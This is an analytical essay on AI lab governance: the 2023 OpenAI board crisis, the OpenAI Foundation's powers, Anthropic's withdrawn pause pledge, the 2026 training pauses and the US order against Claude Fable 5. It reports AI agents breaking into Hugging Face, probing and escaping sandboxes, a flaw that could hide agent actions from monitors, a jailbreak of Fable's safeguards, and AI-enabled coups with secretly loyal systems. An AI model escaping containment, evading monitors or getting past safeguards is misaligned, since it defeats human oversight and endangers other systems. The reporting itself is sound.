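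The venture capital firms Khosla Ventures, Sequoia and Thrive had invested hundreds of millions of dollars, and Fortune (2023) warned that they could lose this money without Altman and Brockman. Investors and Murati spent the weekend trying to get Altman back, and on Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

Microsoft then offered Altman and Brockman jobs. On Monday about 500 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them there unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. By the end of the day the letter had 747 signatures from a staff of 770, or 97 per cent, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee. Sutskever, who said publicly that he had never meant to harm OpenAI, also signed, leaving three directors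 holding out.

Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of what Altman had done wrong, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On Tuesday 21 November, the board agreed to rehire Altman. McCauley, Toner and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him. Altman regained his board seat only in March 2024, after a law firm had reviewed the affair. So the directors achieved something, but far less than they had set out to do.

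### Two accounts of the dismissal

The former directors gave their fullest account under oath in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial. Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI, accused it of abandoning its charitable mission, and lost. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that McCauley described complaints from senior managers, lies and resistance to oversight, and said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Toner testified that one starting point was when Sutskever came to her with his own concerns. He had been weighing them for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

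Altman told the court that there had been misunderstandings and that he was not trying to deceive the board.

The company's account comes from the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents for a committee of the new board. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion and had described its reasons accurately, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had rushed the decision without a full inquiry or warning key stakeholders, and had not expected it to destabilise the company.

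Both sides agree that trust had broken down but disagree about whether that justified dismissing Altman. WilmerHale's finding about safety does not settle that question, because a board that cannot believe its chief executive cannot oversee safety either. McCauley made a similar point when she testified that the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher.

### What the board lacked

The board could have prepared a public explanation that staff could judge for themselves, but it didn't. Murati later testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Yet she spent her two days in charge trying to bring him back. The directors had chosen a successor who shared some of their worries, but they had not secured her support for the dismissal.

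The board also chose Shear before convincing him that it had good reasons for firing Altman. Before appointing either successor, the board could have shown them the evidence and asked whether they would stay if staff and investors objected.

Winning over the staff would have been harder, because the board could not have told 770 employees that it was about to dismiss Altman without him finding out. McCauley testified that after the dismissal, directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup". If Altman had known earlier, he could have started calling earlier. But the board could have prepared a detailed statement for the Friday of the dismissal, when employees knew almost nothing and were deciding whom to believe.

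Microsoft provided the computing power and much of the money. The time to address this dependence was during negotiations over Microsoft's investments, when OpenAI could have asked Microsoft to promise to keep supplying it through a change of leader. By November 2023 the board could only hope for Microsoft's goodwill. The board seemed to have some on Friday, when Microsoft publicly backed Murati, but had lost it by Monday.

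The board lost its options in stages. It had probably lost its chance to get firm terms from Microsoft months or years earlier. Its best chance to win over a successor and prepare an explanation ended when it published the statement on Friday. It could still have released evidence over the weekend, but from Monday it would have had to persuade people who already had somewhere else to go. Even a well-prepared board might have lost, because many employees owned stakes in the company and investors had strong reasons to oppose it. The directors' mistakes make it hard to know how strong their position could have been.

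The board could also have refused to resign and let the company collapse. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that, according to the staff letter, the board had told managers that allowing this would be consistent with the mission. But a collapse would have done little to keep powerful AI out of unsafe hands, because most of the staff would have continued the same research at Microsoft, with no nonprofit board above them.

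### Why the staff could act together

Employees had no vote on who ran OpenAI. They won because the company would have been worth very little without them.

OpenAI's employees could also act alone far more safely than the German soldiers in Wringe's example. An engineer who quit alone in November 2023 could expect a job at Microsoft, and *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) describes the head of Salesforce recruiting them too. Each signature made the next one safer, and everybody could see the total rising, so their situation was much closer to that of the swimmers in the sinking boat.

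Fortune's reporter understood that one of the venture capital firms had helped to draft the employees' letter, so the revolt was not entirely spontaneous. An investor with no power over the board could still help employees put pressure on it.

Small groups have much less of this kind of leverage. A safety team that quits does not threaten the business as 747 people do, unless the rest of the staff will go with it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on a team at OpenAI that studied the risks of AGI, testified that after Altman's return she worried that the new directors had less experience with safety. She left when OpenAI dissolved her team at the end of 2024, and the company carried on.

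Staff leverage does not always favour caution. OpenAI employees used it in 2023 to defeat a board whose job was to put the mission before profit, though in 2026 they used it to help stop Brockman's second donation to the campaign against AI regulation.

### When AI does more of the work

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that leaders have always needed other people's cooperation, and that AI could remove this need. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, but if they are replaced by AI systems that obey only the leader, nobody is left to refuse. The paper is mainly about seizing control of a state, but the same reasoning applies to a company whose employees threaten to leave.

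The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. At the lower figure, each person does the work of 100, so the 23 OpenAI employees whose names were missing from the letter could have done the work of 2,300 people, three times the company's whole staff. A threat by everyone else to leave would then have mattered very little.

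Labs are not there yet. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude was writing about 80 per cent of its code, but writing code is different from deciding what to try next. In September it said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the September ratings, and the 26 per cent covers work that people still supervise.

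Automation may even strengthen some employees' position for a while. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people checking code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 80 for writing code and 20 for checking it. If AI writes the code ten times faster, the project takes 28 days, and checking rises from 20 to 71 per cent of the time. If the checkers walked out, the project would stop, and they could agree to walk out more easily because there are fewer of them than there were programmers. But they would also be cheaper to buy off, and their leverage would last only until AI could check the code too.

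OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, according to alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). Christiano himself thinks it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years.

Chief executives would not necessarily benefit if staff lost their leverage. If the AI systems obeyed the board, directors could dismiss a chief executive without fearing a walkout. A chief executive whom the systems obeyed could ignore both the board and the staff. Davidson and colleagues also warn that somebody could build AI systems with secret loyalties, in which case a board might not learn whom the systems obeyed until it tried to dismiss the chief executive.

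### The foundation's powers since 2025

The nonprofit's formal powers have also changed. In late 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware objected to parts of the plan but accepted a compromise in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics called Not For Private Gain, compares the old and new structures.

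| | November 2023 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of management | Direct | Through company directors, whom it appoints and can remove |
| Mission comes before profit | In all decisions | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Special right to govern AGI | Yes | No |
| Shareholders can remove directors | No | Yes, by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board a year |
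| Nonprofit's stake | About 2 per cent, plus all profits above the caps | 26 per cent, with a right to more shares if the company's value rises tenfold |

The foundation's strongest power is over safety. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in 2026 that it had formally requested delays twice and met no resistance. This is evidence that the committee has effective leverage, though nobody outside OpenAI knows which models he meant or how the delays affected the company. A short delay that managers don't mind also tests that leverage much less than dismissing the chief executive would.

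To do that now, the foundation would have to work through the company's board. But when Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the two boards in September, Kolter was the only foundation director who was not also on the company's board. Altman sits on both. Christiano joined the foundation's board and its safety committee that month, which adds expertise, but Not For Private Gain found no sign that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. OpenAI paused some training in August after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, but the committee's role in the pause is not public.

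The OpenAI foundation is far richer than the 2023 board, with a stake worth close to $200 billion. But that wealth is in OpenAI shares, so a staff revolt would now cost the foundation a great deal of money, whereas the outside directors of 2023 held no shares. The foundation still does not control OpenAI's computing power. California's attorney general is a possible ally, since he can take the foundation's directors to court if they neglect the mission and has no stake in the share price.

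*OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidential papers in June 2026 for a possible stock market listing. Brockman has since said he thinks the company will be ready in 2027. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's powers will survive a listing. Those powers depend on a special class of shares, which only the foundation's board can decide to give up. The board would have to give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or a material cut in those shares' rights.

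## Whether a lab can still slow down alone

Whoever controls a lab can order it to stop training new models, but its rivals can carry on. Anthropic had promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused parts of their work without waiting for anyone else.

### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

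Anthropic made its promise to pause in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) later called its commitments "if-then". If a model proved able to help people make biological weapons, for example, the company would have to adopt stricter safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains that the company would pause development and release if it couldn't adopt them in time. Firstpost quotes the promise as being to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

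Anthropic also hoped that competitors would copy the policy, and that a model crossing a danger threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It already suspected that it could not manage the strictest safeguards alone, and it expected governments to be helping by the time it needed them to.

Anthropic's safety policy partly worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and Anthropic introduced its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025. But governments moved slowly, and it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but those results did not show that it was high either. Trials in real laboratories took so long that more powerful models were available by the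 time they finished. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards when in doubt, but admitted that its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking others to act.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and grades its own progress towards them. Every three to six months it also publishes a report on the risks of its models, which outside experts must review in some circumstances. Under an appendix on competitors, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over them.

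Anthropic's reason was that pausing alone could make the world less safe. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company as writing that if one developer stopped while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor reported that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that a board member preferred responding flexibly over binding the company in advance.

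In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some of them have concluded that no lab's safety commitments are worth anything. Thezvi asks why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic can't.

Anthropic is right that other labs would not stop just because it did. But the promise mattered most when rivals were close behind and safeguards were inadequate, which is when Anthropic no longer wants to keep it. Nobody outside the company could hold it to the old policy, and it can change the new one just as easily. Anthropic had issued three more versions by the end of May.

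### The pauses of 2026

The labs paused several kinds of work, including pretraining and reinforcement learning. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, when it learns from an enormous amount of data. Reinforcement learning comes later, when the model is rewarded for completing tasks.

| Lab and month | Trigger | What stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Its agents broke into Hugging Face | Research runs in which its top models could execute code or use internet tools | OpenAI restored them one project at a time |
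| OpenAI, August | The break-in, and the hacking ability of its new model, Astra | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Resumed after two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | The same | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Resumed on 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests | External hacking tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Lasted several weeks |
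| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pretraining of its next model | Due to start in January |

An even narrower pause came before these. OpenAI wrote in July that it had suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks. It later restored access. The model kept looking for ways out of its sandbox, the closed environment it ran in, whereas earlier models had stopped at the sandbox's limits and gone back to the user.

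OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the August pauses. The company had decided on 7 August that Astra might have reached "Critical", the company's highest rating for hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first time a leading lab had publicly slowed a model because of concerns about such abilities. By 1 September OpenAI had confirmed the rating and judged Astra safe to release, but it was still holding back some smaller experiments (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

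Anthropic initially took a different position, saying on 14 August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of the month it had disclosed temporary pauses of its own, which a former OpenAI employee described to Fortune (2026) as a good first step.

OpenAI has ended its 11-day September pause in frontier AI training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company restarted training only after barring it from the internet. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before resuming training. According to The Tribune's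 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said that none of the agents had found an easy route to the internet that would also hide them from its monitors.

OpenAI also held back a finished model. In late September it dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes a limit until AI is safer* (2026). OpenAI later described this as a postponement to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. On 17 November it released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, for professional use (Exame, *New AIs are already too powerful to be released*, 2026), so customers waited a few weeks longer than planned for a better model.

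Anthropic's November delay was the longest of these pauses and the only one not triggered by an incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted better protection against theft of the next model and better alignment before starting the main training run. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. The delay covers only the main training run. Smaller research projects are continuing and will make up some of the lost time, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026).

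### What the pauses changed

A pause can change the lab's own model, how its rivals act, or when anyone first reaches a given capability. Most of the evidence from 2026 is about the labs' own models and systems.

OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. The test gives a model extremely hard tasks and a chance to attack the security around them instead. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do this in 56 per cent of tests when OpenAI turned its safeguards off, while Astra never tried. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59 per cent for the older model. But OpenAI ran these tests itself. It also credits Astra's better behaviour partly to long-running research, so it is unclear how much the extra weeks helped. The problems with GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that an improvement in one model may not carry over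 to the next.

The repairs in September are better evidence, because OpenAI found the flaws during the pause and fixed them before training restarted. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but as of October the two groups had not verified this.

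I found no evidence that any of the pauses changed when someone will first reach a dangerous capability. Altman said in August that OpenAI still expected to release its next model soon and that the pause would affect later ones (Liu, 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks*). Delaying those later models would postpone the arrival of a dangerous capability only if no other lab reached it first.

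A leading lab that pauses alone can delay the first AI system able to run its own research by no more than its lead over its closest rival, unless the pause also affects the rival. Suppose the leader is on course to build such a system by 1 March and the rival by 19 April, seven weeks later. If the leader pauses for six weeks, it still finishes first, on 12 April, and the world gains six weeks. If it pauses for four months, the rival finishes first, on 19 April, and the world gains seven weeks. The longer pause sets the leader back about eleven weeks more than the shorter one, but gives the world only one extra week.

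### How long a leader could stop

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, published two figures in 2026 that help estimate this lead. The median leading model stays ahead of all others for about seven weeks, and the best open models, which anyone can download, trail the leaders by about four months. A lab that stopped on the day it took the lead could therefore expect another model to overtake its own after about seven weeks, or after three or four weeks if it stopped halfway through that time. It could expect an open model to match the one it had stopped at after about four months.

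OpenAI's 11 days and Anthropic's six weeks are both shorter than the median lead of seven weeks, though Anthropic's only just. But half of all leads are shorter than that, and a lab can't know in advance how long its own will last.

Neither figure measures exactly how long a lab could stop. Seven weeks is how long a *model* leads, and the model that overtakes it may come from the same company. A lab that released a better model every five weeks could stay in front for a year, though each model would lead for only five weeks.

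The figures also compare only released models, but the labs have stronger ones in private. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said in November that their unreleased models surpassed anything on the market in mathematics, science and AI research. A lab that stopped training could stay in front for a while by releasing the models it already had, though its rivals could release theirs too. A pause in pretraining also takes months to show, so the lab might still look like the leader long after it had lost its lead.

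If every American lab stopped, the current gap between American and Chinese labs would understate how long the Americans could wait. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who rides close behind another and keeps up with less effort because there is less wind. Chinese labs learn from the outputs of American models and from methods that American labs have already tested. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. After an American stop, they could still copy what was already public, but they would find it harder to go beyond it.

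This helps much less if only one lab stops, because its followers can follow the next lab instead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei puts the leading American companies no more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. I guess that a leader could stop alone for between a few weeks and a few months. That was long enough for every pause of 2026, but the 2023 promise had no time limit.

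A lab can also lose ground without pausing. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work being monitored. On a fixed budget, a lab could then do only ten months' worth of such work in a year. If computing power is what limits its progress, this would delay it more over the year than any of the 2026 pauses, and rivals that skip the monitoring would avoid the delay.

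### Whether a pause can move anyone else

A leading lab can slow down for longer than its lead would otherwise allow if its pause persuades other labs to slow down too. Amodei has long argued that one company can lead others to adopt better practices, which he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, after which those companies became much more interested in the same practices. He says this works best for the company in the lead, though he admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

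Other labs have copied Anthropic before. They copied its policy in 2023, and when Amodei promised in a September essay to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, OpenAI promised the same. But according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, neither company has given evaluators all the access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Stopping a training run is also harder than copying a policy or admitting a few evaluators.

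There is less evidence that pauses spread. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar reasons for their summer pauses, since both had just had models break into other people's systems. The fact that Anthropic disclosed its pauses about two weeks after OpenAI announced its own is therefore weak evidence of imitation. OpenAI's later calls for restraint did not cause Anthropic's November delay either. Anthropic's share prospectus had already mentioned the delay on 26 October, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a common limit on AI capabilities on 22 November.

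*Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*, a fictional news report, gives a more dramatic version of the argument. In the story, Anthropic pauses and analysts expect its value to fall by $150 billion to $250 billion. Investors panic because they can't tell why it paused or whether other companies will follow. People take the warning seriously because nobody would give up that much money without a good reason.

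The real delay was far smaller and had almost the opposite effect on the share price. Anthropic had been on the stock market for 11 days when Amodei announced the delay, and its shares rose by about 7 per cent that morning. Tech Trenches notes that index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so the essay may not explain the rise. Still, investors evidently didn't think that a six-week delay would ruin the company. Anthropic had released new models on 9 November and had others to sell while it waited.

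Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether a pause is real. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training run begin. One LessWrong commenter wondered whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage of work, as it would have anyway. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle if the pause were a cover for racing ahead. Even Tech Trenches, which is scornful of the announcement, believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

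A lab that can't verify a rival's pause has little reason to match it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than case-by-case decisions to slow down.

Pachocki wants labs to agree on how to measure progress and on what they must show before going past the limit. One measure he suggests is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's models barely improved on this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of the progress in those years came from later stages of training. A limit on perplexity set just below GPT-4's would have stopped very little of that progress, which is one reason Pachocki wants to combine several measures.

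For now, the labs are in much the same position as the three governments that each say they will join if the others do. According to Fudan University's summary, Anthropic in mid-2026 supported a pause only if leading labs in several countries stopped together and could check on one another. Tech Trenches called this a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep. OpenAI's proposed limit also depends on other labs agreeing, and none had agreed when Pachocki published it.

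Governments are another possible audience, but Anthropic's original plan to use its danger thresholds to persuade them to act mostly failed, by its own account. Amodei does not expect setting an example alone to be enough now. He wrote in his November essay that only putting the rules into law would ensure widespread compliance, and he still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

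A pause may be worth taking even if it influences nobody else. Stopping permanently is harder to justify. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post imagined an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome if Anthropic built the most powerful AI quickly, but only 60 per cent if a rival did. On those numbers, stopping permanently would be a mistake unless it was likely to change what the others did. If persuading them all to slow down raised the chance of a good outcome to 90 per cent, stopping would need a two-in-three chance of persuading them to break even.

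A short pause needs much less. Suppose it carries a one in ten chance of losing the lead. The chance of a good outcome then falls from 80 to 78 per cent if nothing else changes, so the pause breaks even if it has a one in six chance of persuading everyone. It also pays for itself if the extra work raises Anthropic's own chance of success from 80 to a little over 82 per cent. (A brief pause is probably less persuasive than a permanent one, too.)

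Pausing can also help a lab keep its researchers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left OpenAI without the August pause. A lab loses less by pausing when a rival is delayed at the same time, as OpenAI was in September. Anthropic may not have that advantage if it decides in January that it needs more time.

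## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

A government can stop a lab without waiting for its rivals to stop. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in under five hours. This was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026).

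Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are versions of the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of trusted organizations, to help them defend their systems. Fable 5 went to the public with more safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests.

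### From launch to shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak), and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's best models. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

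A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic kept them running. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who posted a note under the same title, had a script sending Fable a greeting every minute. The script got its last reply just before 9:59 p.m.

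The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic could have avoided the order. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A source close to the company denied this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying officials gave Anthropic no details and the company never refused to fix anything. Another person close to the company told Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had approved Fable before its release.

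The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence users in China or Russia could obtain the models. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to a government-approved list of 111 with access to an earlier Mythos model. One of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China.

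### How serious the jailbreak was

In Amazon's tests, Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tried could write the same demonstration, including one of its own smaller models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

An administration official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they did not reach Mythos's level. This is a fair point, since a gap in the safeguards matters more when the model behind them is more dangerous. Anthropic answers that this gap led only to routine defensive work, not to any of the abilities that make Mythos special. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who also thought the government had overreacted.

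Anthropic had deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many harmless requests as well as harmful ones. A jailbreak could therefore get past them without producing anything harmful, and Anthropic says Amazon's jailbreak was one of these. It also says that probably no AI model will ever be completely immune to jailbreaks. If so, a government that withdrew every model with a known jailbreak would soon withdraw all models.

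### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). An individual is a foreign person if they are neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. American law treats giving controlled technology to such a person inside the United States as an export to their home country, called a deemed export.

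Anthropic therefore could not comply just by blocking connections from abroad. It would also have had to identify the foreigners among its users in the United States and its own employees. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people sign up for AI services with an email address and are not asked their nationality. Many also use a model indirectly, through software that their employer has connected to it. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell foreigners from Americans that evening, so it cut off access for everyone.

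According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick that night after realizing the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick told him this was the goal.

The order did not forbid Americans in the United States to use Fable. Anthropic cut off everyone only because it did not know which customers were foreign nationals. A lab that had checked passports at sign-up could have obeyed the order and kept serving Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, has since advised companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals. If labs and their customers do this, a similar order in future will shut out fewer people.

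### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a company that it now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. Commerce had often used such letters to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One is a regulation about military intelligence users in a short list of countries, including Russia and China. The order, however, applied to foreigners from every country. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

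Sending a model's weights abroad would be the clearest case of an export. The weights are the numbers that make up the model, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. But Fable's users only send requests and get answers back, while the weights stay on the servers. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

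The government could reply that foreign labs can copy some of Fable's abilities by training their own models on its answers, which is known as distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code, which programmers write, from its object code, which a computer runs. Engineers can do this with a lot of work, yet the deemed-export rule covers only source code. If the chance of reconstruction does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make access to Fable one.

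The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's authority at least plausible. Some of Fable's answers might be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to develop tools for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking those answers, but to block all of them the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted, which the two sides disagreed about. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to foreign remote access, because the law had not traditionally covered it.

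Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left a court little time to rule.

### What the government got in return

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. A US official told Axios that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, thought Anthropic's first changes were not good enough. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks more programming requests that are harmless, and some users complained that Fable had come back worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

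On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable stayed offline until Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and public access to Fable resumed on 1 July.

In return, according to DW, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick can bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these promises or if circumstances change.

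In its announcement, Anthropic also offered government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this was already happening, since the company had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years. But Anthropic now risked another shutdown if it stopped cooperating. That risk was expensive for a company preparing to sell shares to the public, as Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

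The government also gained leverage over other labs. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for labs to show the government new models before release. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau that handles export controls, told Congress in July that companies now knew he had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process, according to S&P Global (2026). The government never has to defend its order in court if labs hold models back when asked.

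### Objections from Congress and security experts

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). They asked for the tests behind the decision, and asked whether Commerce had held other models to the same standard and who would decide when Fable could return. They also asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and the public, as the law on emerging technology requires. Kessler later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the kind of letter Commerce had used for the order did not need one.

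More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. They argued that it took the best tools away from people defending computer systems without any real risk to justify it. But Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, said he agreed with the government and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning", according to Steptoe.

Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable. Anthropic did not object to the government having this power, but said it should come from a law with a transparent and fair process, and that the June order had neither.

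### What the order left alone

| Target | Effect of the order |
|---|---|
| Use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Stopped for everyone in under five hours |
| Anthropic's other models | None |
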